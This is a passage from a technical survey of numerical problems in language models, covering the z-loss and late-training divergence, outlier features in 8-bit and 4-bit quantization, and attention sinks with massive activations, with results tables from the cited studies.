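Yet centering prevented divergence in models trained without weight decay. Centering would change nothing in exact arithmetic, so the divergence must come from inexact arithmetic. Stollenwerk and colleagues assumed rounding was responsible, but they didn't vary the number format, which would have required more computation.

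### Testing the rounding explanation

Chen and colleagues ran that test nine months later while studying what they call time-bomb spikes, in which a run seems healthy for most of training and then diverges for good. They trained models with 404 million weights on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times the amount that makes the most efficient use of computing power at that size. Two runs with different learning rates had nearly identical loss curves for most of training. Then the run with the higher rate stopped improving, and its loss climbed until the end. In smaller models, shorter runs ended before the problem became severe, so a developer could easily miss it in a trial run.

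For the precision test, the researchers used models with 28 million weights and changed only the number format of the output layer. In one version, the layer stored its weights and did its calculations in 32 bits. In another, it kept 32-bit weights but converted them to bf16 for each calculation, which is standard practice. In the third, it also stored the weights and Adam's averages in bf16. The table shows how many of five runs, each with a different random seed, ended in a delayed divergence. A dash marks an untested setting.

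| Output layer | Rate 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| 32-bit weights, bf16 calculations | – | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| bf16 for everything | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At the highest learning rate, every run with bf16 calculations failed and no 32-bit run did. Logits grew in the 32-bit runs too, so growth alone didn't cause the failures. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the precision and the failures disappeared. The runs that used bf16 for everything are harder to interpret, since storing weights in bf16 also erases small updates, which could itself harm training.

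Chen and colleagues also measured the rounding error directly by recomputing the logits in 32 bits from the same final vectors at regular intervals and comparing them with the bf16 logits. In the failing runs, the error grew by orders of magnitude before the loss rose. Relative to the spread of the logits, the error was largest when the mean logit was far from zero compared with that spread, as the rounding explanation predicts.

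Chen and colleagues found that the z-loss, embedding centering and their own new remedy each kept the error small and prevented divergence in all five runs. They conclude that the three work for the same reason, although they change the loss, the embeddings and the optimizer respectively.

One experiment by Chen and colleagues complicates this account. Other researchers had found a different rounding error, in the gradient of the loss. When a model is very confident, the gradient for the correct token can round to zero while the others don't, so the gradients no longer cancel. Chen and colleagues tried a corrected loss function that avoids this. When everything used bf16, all five runs still failed, but later. With the standard mixture of formats, none of the five failed during the experiment, even though the logits and their rounding error kept growing. Errors in the logits therefore can't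 be the only cause under standard conditions. They may cause divergence only when combined with errors in the gradient, or the corrected runs may have needed more time to fail.

The comment in T5X had identified rounding as the danger years before the 2026 work. The later work explained why rounding becomes a problem only late in training and showed that higher precision prevents it. Developers had been using the z-loss successfully without knowing either of these things. Their reason for using it concerned number formats, and they didn't need to know what any weight represented.

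### Plain momentum in the output layer

The explanation led to a new fix. Because the drift comes from Adam's division by the second-moment estimate, Chen and colleagues trained the output layer with plain momentum, which follows a running sum of past gradients without that division. The updates then cancel over the vocabulary, as the gradients do. They kept Adam for the rest of the network.

But Adam's division also enlarges the updates for rare words, and without it most of the output embeddings learn slowly. The researchers compensated by raising the momentum coefficient from 0.9 to 0.99, which makes steps ten times as large when gradients are steady.

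They compared the remedies in models with 404 million weights at very high learning rates. These models had no learned gain in their normalization layers, which also made them prone to fast spikes. The table gives the final loss.

| Output layer | Rate 0.1 | 0.145 | 0.21 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 3.295 | 3.248 | diverged | diverged |
| Adam with centering | 3.172 | 3.221 | diverged | diverged |
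| Adam with z-loss | 3.161 | 3.213 | 3.289 | diverged |
| Momentum of 0.99 | 3.186 | 3.180 | 3.169 | 3.167 |

Momentum was the only one of these options that worked at every rate, and its results barely depended on the rate. At the lowest rate in the table, though, the z-loss gave a slightly better model. Centering stopped working at a lower rate than the z-loss did here, although Stollenwerk and colleagues had ranked centering higher. The two were nearly equal in five further runs of each at a rate of 0.15. The case for replacing the z-loss with centering is therefore weaker than the January study suggested.

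Momentum prevented the divergence when the output layer used bf16 for everything, but the model learned noticeably more slowly than with the other remedies. Computing the output layer in 32 bits is the most direct solution, but this layer involves one of the largest multiplications in the model, and 32-bit logits take up twice the memory. The z-loss adds little overhead by comparison. It increased training time by 6.4 percent for Stollenwerk and colleagues' smallest model and by 0.8 percent for their largest.

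Chen and colleagues warn that they provoked these failures with unusually high learning rates, and that their findings may not fully carry over to large models under normal conditions. They tried momentum on a model with 1.4 billion weights, where it reached a lower training loss than Adam with or without the z-loss, but they ran each version only once.

### Side effects and Marin's tests

The z-loss can also produce large gradients. Its gradient passes back from the logits through the output matrix, which amplifies some directions more than others, so two models with the same z-loss can receive very different updates. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* tested this by continuing to train GPT-2 with a version of the penalty that pulls $\log Z$ towards the logarithm of the vocabulary size instead of zero. At the usual coefficient, the z-loss hardly changed perplexity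 (21.07, compared with 21.05 without it). At ten times that coefficient, perplexity was again almost the same, but the 99th percentile of gradient norms was 47.8 instead of 5.6. Most steps had small gradients and a few had very large ones, which can cause problems under Adam. Combining the z-loss with centered embeddings brought the 99th percentile back to 5.7.

Marin's experience suggests that the value of the z-loss depends heavily on the rest of the training recipe. The project tested whether to use the z-loss by default after its 8-billion-weight model's loss rose slowly, for unexplained reasons, at very low learning rates. Marin's *ZLoss vs Not 1.4B* describes two pairs of runs, with 1.4 billion weights and 42 billion tokens, in which the z-loss had no discernible effect on the loss or on test scores.

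The z-loss unexpectedly made the output layer's weights grow considerably larger, even though the penalty is supposed to keep logits small. The developers' explanation is that the logits depend on the output weights multiplied by the learned gain of the last normalization layer, and the z-loss limits only the product. The gain shrank, which left room for the weights to grow. The developers decided that using the z-loss by default was "probably fine".

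In August 2026 Marin tested the z-loss again for a newer recipe it planned to use for a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion weights. The developers removed one feature at a time from a small model. According to Chen and colleagues, removing the z-loss made the results substantially worse.

The two tests differ in too many ways to say exactly why the z-loss mattered in only one of them. For example, the newer recipe uses a different optimizer, which keeps the size of the weights fixed. But the drift explanation accounts for the earlier result. The earlier models were trained on about 30 tokens per weight, while Chen and colleagues saw delayed divergences in models trained on 240 or more. The earlier runs also used weight decay, which delays the problem. A short, stable run has little drift for the z-loss to correct, so a developer who tested the penalty only on such runs could reasonably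 decide to leave it out and then have a much longer run diverge near its end.

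## Outlier features and 8-bit quantization

Large numbers also cause rounding problems after training, when developers try to run a finished model with fewer bits per number. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up at least 350 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, and just running the model takes five 80-gigabyte processors, according to *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022). Quantizing the model to 8-bit integers would halve the memory. But the simple 8-bit methods that worked on small language models ruined many of the large ones.

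Researchers traced the damage to outlier features, a few hidden dimensions whose activations are far larger than the rest across many tokens and layers. They had a working fix in 2022, before anyone knew what these dimensions did or where they came from.

### Absmax quantization

The most common 8-bit method, absmax quantization, scales a list of numbers so that the largest one, ignoring signs, becomes 127. It then rounds each number to the nearest integer:

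$$q_i = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{127\,x_i}{\max_j |x_j|}\right)$$

Dividing the integers by the same factor approximately recovers the original numbers. For the vector (0.5, −1.2, 60), the factor is 127/60, or about 2.12. The integers are 1, −3 and 127, which come back as 0.47, −1.42 and 60. The 60 is exact, but −1.2 is off by 18 percent, and any number smaller than about 0.24 in magnitude would become zero. Without the 60, the factor would be about 106, and the other two numbers would come back as 0.501 and −1.2.

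The obvious remedy is to give the large number its own factor, but matrix multiplication makes this difficult. If $X$ holds one row of activations per token and $W$ holds the weights, each output is a sum over the hidden dimensions $h$:

$$Y_{ij} = \sum_h X_{ih} W_{hj}$$

A scaling factor for each token $i$, or for each column $j$ of the weights, can move outside the sum, so the program can add the integers and rescale once at the end. A factor that changes with the dimension $h$ has to stay inside the sum, and fast 8-bit hardware can't rescale between additions. The outliers sit in the same few dimensions for most tokens, so a separate factor for each token doesn't help.

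Xiao and colleagues simulated both options on OPT-66B, a Meta model that averaged 69.5 percent accuracy on four tests when run in 16 bits. Its accuracy fell to 32.9 percent with one scaling factor per token, but was 69.4 percent with one per dimension, which the hardware doesn't support efficiently.

### Counting the outliers

In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) investigated at what model size 8-bit methods fail and why. They examined ten models with up to 13 billion weights, from three organizations that used different training software, to rule out a software bug.

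They counted a dimension as an outlier feature if its activations reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25 percent of layers and at least 6 percent of token positions. They chose these thresholds by experiment. Quantization stopped worsening perplexity once they handled every value of 6 or more separately, and the 25 percent rule left exactly one outlier feature in their smallest model.

Between 6 and 6.7 billion weights, the share of layers with outliers jumped from 65 to 100 percent, and the share of affected token positions from 35 to 75 percent. Simple 8-bit methods began to fail at about the same size. But the 6-billion-weight model was EleutherAI's GPT-J and the 6.7-billion one came from Meta, so they differed in more than size. When the researchers plotted the same measurements against perplexity, the increase was smooth. They concluded that outliers depend on how well a model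 predicts text, and that size is only one of several factors that affect prediction.

In the 6.7-billion-weight model, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six dimensions. None of the models examined had more than seven outlier dimensions.

The researchers then set these dimensions to zero. Perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000 percent, and the largest attention share fell from about 40 percent to about 20 percent on average. Zeroing seven random dimensions instead raised perplexity by about 0.1 percent. Unlike measuring maxima alone, this test shows that the model depends on these dimensions and that even small errors in them would substantially worsen its predictions, but it doesn't show what the model uses them for.

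*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) reports that outlier dimensions generally act as a specialized module that predicts frequent tokens by interacting with the output matrix.

### 16 bits for a few dimensions, 8 bits for the rest

The fix in *LLM.int8()* splits each large matrix multiplication in two. The program looks for dimensions in which any activation reaches 6 and puts them in a set $O$. It multiplies those columns of $X$ by the matching rows of $W$ in 16 bits. It quantizes everything else to 8 bits, with one factor per token and one per weight column, and adds the two results:

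$$XW \approx \sum_{h \in O} X_h W_h \;+\; S \cdot \sum_{h \notin O} X_h^{\text{int8}}\, W_h^{\text{int8}}$$

Here $S$ undoes the scaling. In the earlier example, the 60 would go to the 16-bit part, and 0.5 and −1.2 would be scaled to use nearly the full range of 8-bit integers. More than 99.9 percent of the values still go through the 8-bit part, so handling the outliers separately uses only about 0.1 percent more memory.

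The table gives perplexity on a standard collection of web text (lower is better).

| Method | 125 million weights | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| Absmax, one factor per matrix | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| Absmax, factors per token and weight column | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
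| The same with outliers in 16 bits | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

The model with 13 billion weights did worse than the one with 1.3 billion under plain absmax, but it matched full precision when the outliers were kept in 16 bits. Absmax also badly degraded the smallest model, so outliers that spread through every layer can't be the only reason 8-bit quantization fails.

The method cut the memory needed for the open model BLOOM-176B by a factor of 1.96. It also allowed OPT-175B to run on eight 24-gigabyte consumer graphics cards, which could previously run only models up to OPT-66B.

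The main weakness of the split method was its speed. Dettmers and colleagues measured a twofold speedup for the very large multiplications in a model with 175 billion weights, but found that smaller models could slow down. Xiao and colleagues timed whole models on texts of 256 tokens and found the split method slower than running in 16 bits. It took 237 milliseconds per batch instead of 153 for OPT-13B, and 388 instead of 343 for OPT-30B.

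### Are outliers a product of size?

Results from two models of almost the same size suggest that large models don't inevitably develop outliers, although many readers took the jump at 6.7 billion weights to mean that they do. Xiao and colleagues found that a simple 8-bit method cut OPT-175B's average accuracy from 71.6 to 32.3 percent, but BLOOM-176B's only from 68.2 to 64.2 percent.

Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, looked for the difference in how developers train their models. At the AI company Cohere, they repeatedly trained the same 6-billion-weight design from scratch, changing one setting at a time, and quantized the results to 8 bits without treating outliers specially. Quantization lowered average performance by 0.09 percent with a weight decay of 0.1 and by 1.36 percent with a weight decay of 0.001. Gradient clipping also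 made the model easier to quantize, and dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training, made it harder.

The number format used in training mattered too. Models trained in fp16 lost more accuracy than models trained in bf16, a newer 16-bit format with a wider range. In the layer the researchers examined most closely, the typical rounding error was 6.9 times as large with fp16 training. This fits the comparison above, since Meta trained OPT-175B in fp16 and BLOOM's developers used bf16.

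The team then used its best settings to train a model with 52 billion weights. On three tests, 8-bit quantization lowered its score by 0.01 percent, compared with about 42 percent for OPT-66B. A model with far more than 6.7 billion weights can therefore be easy to quantize.

It's less clear that these settings explain why OPT was so hard to quantize. Combining fp16 with a low weight decay lowered the Cohere model's performance by only 1.73 percent, while a standard 8-bit method lowered the average accuracy of OPT-6.7B from 64.9 to 42.5 percent. Something else about OPT must have contributed. Ahmadian and colleagues also couldn't count outliers the way *LLM.int8()* did, because a threshold of 6 was too high for all of their models. The variants of the definition they tried didn't clearly predict which models would quantize badly.

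### Why outliers sit in single dimensions

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examines why the outliers sit in a few coordinates of the residual stream. Components reach the stream only through weight matrices, so rotating the whole stream and adjusting the matrices to match gives a model that computes the same function. Because the architecture gives single coordinates almost no special role, a large feature should spread over all $d$ of them, with about $1/\sqrt d$ of its size in each.

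The researchers, at Anthropic, measured this with kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far from the rest:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(x-\mu)^4\right]}{\sigma^4}$$

Activations in a residual stream with no preferred coordinates should have a kurtosis of 3, the same as a bell curve. In one model with 200 million weights, the kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same activations.

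They then ruled out possible causes one at a time. Layer normalization treats coordinates slightly differently from one another, so they replaced it with a version that doesn't, and the outliers remained. Rounding could favor keeping large features in separate coordinates, so they rotated a finished model, and its loss barely changed. They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. This model learned just as well, and its stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the outliers remained in the coordinates that the layers used for their own computations.

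That left the Adam optimizer, which gives each weight its own step size and so depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only provisionally because they hadn't trained a model with another optimizer. A follow-up post on the forum LessWrong, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, describes that experiment on a model with 12 million weights, which had no preferred coordinates when trained with plain gradient descent.

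Adam better explains why outliers line up with single dimensions than how large they get. Ahmadian and colleagues also trained their 52-billion-weight model with a version of Adam, and the model quantized almost perfectly. The two studies are compatible if Adam concentrates large features in a few dimensions and other training choices determine their size.

*S2D* (2026) found that outliers in vision models trained with Adam became more severe as training grew longer and larger in scale, and it attributes them to the directions in the weight matrices with the largest singular values. Ahmadian and colleagues had seen something similar in their own models, where the largest singular value was four times as large in the fp16 model as in the bf16 model.

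### Training without outliers

If training choices cause outliers, developers should be able to prevent them by training differently. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) tested changes to the architecture and the optimizer, including a transformer block without the usual normalization layers, in models with up to 7 billion weights. For *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (2025), Park, Lee and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on a trillion tokens. They replaced Adam with Muon, gave each normalization layer a single gain instead of one per dimension, and added a learned matrix to spread out the embeddings.

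The model's excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models. After quantization to 4 bits, it averaged 35.7 on ten tests, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. The changes added only 2 percent overhead to training. This is strong evidence that a useful model doesn't need outliers, though the team made three changes at once and worked with far fewer than 6.7 billion parameters.

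*TWEO* keeps the architecture and instead adds a simple term to the training loss, much as the z-loss does for output logits. The largest activations fell from more than 10,000 to less than 20. (Activations this extreme usually occur only at particular tokens and have a partly separate explanation.)

But removing outliers doesn't guarantee that a model will quantize well. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models with six optimizers to the same loss, then quantized them to 4 bits by plain rounding. Muon's models had the smallest outliers, measured as the largest activation divided by the median, and those trained with Shampoo, another optimizer that works on whole matrices, had the largest. Yet at 1.5 billion weights, the Shampoo model scored 63.9 percent after quantization, the Adam model 62.5 and the Muon model only 47.8.

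Their explanation is that an outlier measurement in one layer misses what happens to the error afterwards. If $h_\ell$ is the activation vector after layer $\ell$ and $\Delta h_\ell$ is the change that quantization causes, the relative error splits exactly into three terms:

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta h_\ell\rVert^2}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert^2} = A_\ell + B_\ell + C_\ell$$

$A_\ell$ comes from errors in earlier layers, $B_\ell$ from quantizing the current layer, and $C_\ell$ from how the two combine. Outliers mainly affect $B_\ell$, so a network with small outliers can still do badly if its layers amplify errors from earlier layers. The total error predicted accuracy well, but the size of the outliers did not.

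These results are hard to reconcile with those of Park and colleagues, whose Muon model did much better in 4 bits than their Adam model. They also changed the normalization and the embeddings, and trained on about 700 tokens per weight instead of 20. Any of these differences could contribute to the discrepancy.

### Shifting and rotating the outliers

Most developers have to work with models that already have outliers. SmoothQuant avoids the slow 16-bit part of the earlier method by moving some of the difficulty into the weights. Weights are easier to quantize because their sizes are more even. For each dimension $j$, the method divides the activations by a factor $s_j$ and multiplies the matching weights by it, which leaves the product unchanged:

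$$s_j = \frac{\max |X_j|^{\alpha}}{\max |W_j|^{1-\alpha}}$$

Suppose one dimension has activations up to 60 and weights up to 0.15, and another has activations up to 1.2 and weights up to 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the factors are 20 and 2. The largest activations become 3 and 0.6, so the gap between the dimensions shrinks from 50-fold to 5-fold. The largest weights also become 3 and 0.6, so the weights are less even than before. For OPT-175B, the method worked well only with $\alpha$ between about 0.4 and 0.6. Lower values left the activations too hard to quantize, and higher values made the weights too hard to quantize.

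SmoothQuant computes the factors from the largest activations on 512 sample sentences and builds them into the weights before the model runs. On seven tests, its fastest version kept OPT-175B's average accuracy at 66.8 percent, compared with 66.9 in 16 bits and 35.5 with simple 8-bit quantization. It ran OPT-30B up to 1.56 times as fast as in 16 bits. With SmoothQuant, a model with 530 billion weights fit on eight processors instead of sixteen and ran at about the same speed.

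*DFRot* (2024) points out that this scaling only transfers outliers from activations to weights, and struggles when they are very large. Rotation spreads them out instead. For any rotation matrix $R$,

$$(XR)(R^\top W) = XW$$

so a program can rotate the activations, quantize them, and multiply by weights that it has rotated to match. This is the same property that Elhage and colleagues had used as a diagnostic test. The usual choice is a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all $1$ or $-1$ before scaling. In two dimensions it replaces a pair of numbers with their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt 2$, so (60, −1.2) becomes about (41.6, 43.3). The benefit grows with the number of dimensions. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, the 60 would contribute less than 1 to each entry.

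*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) used rotations to run Llama 2 70B with weights, activations, and stored keys and values all in 4 bits. Perplexity rose by at most 0.47, and the model kept 99 percent of its accuracy on other tasks. At 6 and 8 bits, rotated Llama 2 models lost nothing, even with plain rounding and no sample data. The method requires knowing how a transformer's parts fit together, but not what any dimension represents.

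Later methods train the rotation instead of choosing it at random, or combine it with scaling. *OffQ* (Wang, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact, found by measurement, that the most extreme tokens in a model all point in nearly the same direction. The method rotates that direction into one coordinate, then applies a Hadamard matrix. Values such as 41.6 and 43.3 are about 42.4 minus and plus 0.85, so the program can store 42.4 as a shared offset and quantize only the small remainders.

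### Outliers in 4-bit training

Training in 4 bits is harder than running a finished model in 4 bits, because rounding also affects the gradients and the outliers keep changing. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format stores each number as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign. Each block of 16 numbers has its own scaling factor, so an outlier reduces precision only in its own block. If the largest number in a block is 60, the factor is 10 and the smallest nonzero magnitude the block can represent is 5, so 0.5 and −1.2 both round to zero.

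*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes how NVIDIA used the format to train a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. Training diverged when every linear layer used 4 bits, and NVIDIA found by experiment that the last few layers were responsible. It kept 16 percent of the linear layers in bf16, mostly near the end of the network. It also applied small Hadamard rotations when computing the weights' gradients, and rounded gradients up or down at random so that the errors average out. For example, a value of 1.2 has a 60 percent chance of becoming 1 and a 40 percent chance of becoming 1.5.

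The 4-bit model's loss stayed within 1 percent of the 8-bit model's for most of training, and the gap grew to slightly above 1.5 percent at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 percent and the 8-bit model scored 62.62 percent. On coding tests, the 4-bit model was about 3 points behind.

Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, tracked where outliers appeared during such runs. The outliers drifted between dimensions for roughly the first 5,000 steps and later settled in a small, fixed set of "hot channels". The researchers attribute the outliers partly to the softmax in attention and partly to SwiGLU, a common feedforward design that multiplies two transformed copies of the same input. When the weights that produce the two copies become similar, as they did during training, doubling a large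 input roughly quadruples the output. *PowLU* (2026) reports that replacing SwiGLU with another function suppressed outlier channels in a model with 7.9 billion weights.

Since the hot channels stop moving, a program only needs to check for them occasionally. The team's method finds them by size and adds back part of what rounding removed, much like the 2022 fix. Combined with higher precision for a few sensitive operations, it reduced the loss gap with bf16 from 0.94 to 0.58 percent in a model with 1.3 billion weights.

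Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a simpler remedy through a different measurement in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*. They split each activation into a mean, taken over all tokens for its dimension, and a remainder. Early in training, the largest 0.1 percent of activations came mostly from the remainder, but late in training, in the deep layers, the mean typically accounted for about 95 percent of their squared size.

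Most of these outliers therefore came from a constant that the program could subtract. If a dimension holds 59, 60 and 61 for three tokens, the program can store their average, 60, once and quantize only −1, 0 and 1. In a model with 0.6 billion weights, subtracting the average left a loss gap of 1.19 percent, compared with 2.05 percent for NVIDIA's Hadamard method. Using both methods reduced the gap to 0.94 percent. Subtracting the average added 2.2 percent to the training time, about 30 percent of what the Hadamard method added.

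These comparisons mostly use the loss to measure success, which can hide some of the damage. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained small models on invented biographies, with each person appearing between 1 and 256 times. Models trained in simulated NVFP4 needed 1.32 times as many appearances as bf16 models to recall the same facts, although their losses differed by only 0.5 percent. When they mixed the biographies into ordinary web text, the factor was 1.52 and the losses differed by 2 percent.

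Part of the harm comes from Adam's second-moment estimate. Rounding errors in the gradients raise it even when they average to zero, so every step gets smaller. If the squared error is $r$ times the usual squared gradient, a fact must appear about $\sqrt{1+r}$ times as often to be learned. A higher learning rate doesn't solve the problem, because it amplifies the errors along with the useful part of the update. In the tests on biographies alone, Lu and Zhang's adaptation of NVIDIA's recipe closed 60 percent of the loss gap but only 42 percent of the gap in learning facts. Their main experiments used models with about 40 million weights or fewer, so the harm at 12 billion weights could be quite different.

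## Attention sinks and massive activations

Outlier features span whole dimensions, but the most extreme activations in a language model, called massive activations, occur at only a few tokens, usually the first. These tokens, called attention sinks, also tend to receive a large share of the attention despite carrying little relevant information. Sinks became a practical problem in 2023, when researchers tried to delete old text from a model's memory and its predictions became much worse.

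### Deleting the first four tokens

A model that generates text caches the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. In a long conversation, the cache eventually holds more tokens than the model processed together in training, which makes the model's predictions worse. A simple approach is window attention, which keeps only the keys and values of the most recent tokens.

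Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that window attention fails as soon as the first tokens leave the cache. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with a window of 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when the cache kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

The opening words of a book can't be very informative about a page near the end. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks raised perplexity only to 5.60, so the position of these tokens matters much more than their content. This fits attention plots for Llama 2 7B, where heads throughout the model attended heavily to the first token after the first two layers.

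The softmax formula shows why deleting such a token does so much damage. Suppose a head compares a query with ten tokens, and the logit is 5 for the first token and 0 for the other nine. The first token gets 94.3 percent of the attention and each of the others gets 0.6 percent. Without the first token, each of the others gets 11.1 percent, more than 17 times as much. The head used to add almost nothing from these nine tokens, and now it adds the full average of their value vectors.

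The fix, StreamingLLM, keeps the first four tokens in the cache along with a sliding window of recent ones. It also numbers tokens by their position in the cache. If the cache holds tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8, StreamingLLM numbers them 0 to 6, so the distance between tokens never exceeds the cache length. Models from the Llama 2, MPT, Falcon and Pythia families kept a stable perplexity over 4 million tokens without retraining.

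StreamingLLM generated each token up to 22.2 times as fast as the only alternative with acceptable quality, mostly because that alternative recomputes the whole window for every new token. In a test that strung exam questions together into one long stream, Llama 2 70B Chat with StreamingLLM answered 91.4 percent of the easier questions correctly, about as many as when it received each question separately. With plain window attention, it answered 0.1 percent correctly. StreamingLLM still doesn't let the model use text that has left the window.

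Xiao and colleagues found this fix by measuring perplexity and plotting attention. They proposed a reason for sinks to exist but didn't trace how any weight produced one.

### A head with nothing to retrieve

A head's attention shares must add up to one, even when no earlier token contains anything the head can use. The head can put the unneeded attention on a sink, and if the sink's value vector is small, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. The first token is a convenient sink because every later token can attend to it.

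Some heads seem to switch on and off in this way. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) recounts two earlier case studies. A head in Google's Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start of the text. A head in Llama 2 7B is active on computer code and attends to the first token on ordinary prose.

If this account is right, a head that could hand out less than a full unit of attention wouldn't need a sink. Adding 1 to the softmax denominator makes that possible:

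$$\mathrm{softmax}_1(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the nine ordinary tokens from the earlier example each have a logit of −5 and there is no sink, the usual softmax still gives each of them 11.1 percent of the attention. The modified softmax gives each 0.6 percent and leaves the remaining 94.3 percent unassigned. The nine tokens get the same shares as they did with the sink, because the extra 1 acts like an additional token whose logit is always 0 and whose value vector is zero.

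Xiao and colleagues tested this by training models with 160 million weights, and the results only partly support the simple account. The model with the extra 1 still depended on its first tokens. Its perplexity was 29,214 with none of them in the cache, 19.90 with one and 18.01 with four. Another model had a learned placeholder token at the start of every training text, and it reached 18.01 with just that token and the recent ones. A fixed constant may be too rigid, since it gives every head the same threshold. A more flexible version gives each head $h$ its own learned number $b_h$ and replaces the 1 with $e^{b_h}$:

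$$\frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{b_h} + \sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A head with a high $b_h$ puts almost no attention on any token unless one has an unusually high logit, while a head with a very low $b_h$ behaves almost exactly like an ordinary head.

### Four activations out of 40,000

Sink tokens also have a few very large activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call an activation massive if it is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. On a short sentence, one layer of Llama 2 7B produced about 40,000 activations, and at most four were massive. The largest was 2,622, while the median was 0.2. The massive activations always occurred in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first period or line break.

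The researchers set these four activations to zero in the layer where they first appear. Perplexity became infinite, and average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95 to 36.75 percent. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. But replacing the four values with their averages over other texts kept accuracy at 68.94 percent. The model therefore depends on these values being large, but they don't carry information about the text. They act as constants, like the fixed offsets that designers often build into a network.

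Massive activations are distinct from the outlier features that *LLM.int8()* isolated. By that paper's definition, Llama 2 7B has 10 outlier features and Llama 2 13B has 25, none of them in a dimension with massive activations.

Sun, Chen and colleagues also linked the constants to attention. In Llama 2 7B, massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2, and from layer 3 on, attention concentrates on the tokens that have them. These tokens add nearly the same vector to a head's output for every query. The researchers then trained a small GPT-2 model in which each head had an extra learned key and value, so that the constant no longer had to come from a token in the text. Massive activations disappeared, and the model performed equally well. They remained in a comparison model that had only an added sink token.

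Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, credit earlier work with linking the large numbers to a few closely aligned weights. They then worked out in detail how one or two early feedforward layers create them. Because these layers use SwiGLU, a token vector $h$ that triggers the effect produces a roughly quadratic output in an affected dimension:

$$\lambda\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

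where $\lambda$ is unusually large and $s$ is a fixed direction that the affected dimensions share. A token whose vector points three times as strongly along $s$ gets nine times the output. Later layers barely change the result, and a layer near the end cancels it by adding a similar number with the opposite sign.

The first token nearly always triggers the effect because it can attend only to itself. The early attention layers therefore apply the same linear transformation to it regardless of the text that follows, and this turns its vector towards $s$. In the seven models tested, more than 98 percent of tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

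Normalization then makes the vectors for these tokens almost identical before they reach the attention heads. Suppose a vector of 4,096 numbers has entries of 2,600 and 1,500, and the rest are about 0.2. RMSNorm divides by the vector's length, about 3,002, and multiplies by 64. The two large entries become about 55 and 32, and the others shrink to about 0.004. Very little information about the original word remains, so the token's key is nearly constant, and a head can learn queries that match it.

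Other groups have independently located the same event. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also trace it to a single early layer in each model, where the normalization weights and the feedforward weights both amplify the first token. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrow the trigger to one number in the input to that feedforward layer. When that number passes a threshold, the layer's output becomes massive.

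These are mechanistic analyses of actual weights, but they don't fully explain why training produces massive activations. The activations still appeared when Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models without SwiGLU. Their values reached 3,369 with an ordinary feedforward design and 637 in a model with only attention layers, where they built up gradually over several layers.

### Clipping and gating for quantization

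In *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort of Qualcomm had already used the idea of idle heads to make models easier to quantize. They found that in BERT, an older Google language model, more than 97 percent of outliers occurred at separator tokens, periods and commas. An attention head connected to the dimension with the most outliers gave almost all of its attention to these tokens. Their value vectors were small, so the head barely changed the residual stream.

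They reasoned that such a head pushes the network to produce larger and larger values. Suppose a head attends to a sink and 99 other tokens. To leave the others only 1 percent of the attention, the sink's logit must be 9.2 higher than theirs. To leave them 0.01 percent, it must be 13.8 higher, and to leave them nothing, infinitely higher. Layer normalization shrinks large inputs, so the feedforward layer before it has to produce an extreme value to create a wide gap. Since softmax never outputs an exact zero, the gradient can keep widening the gap throughout training.

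Bondarenko and colleagues tried two ways to let a head do nothing without such values. Clipped softmax stretches the shares slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

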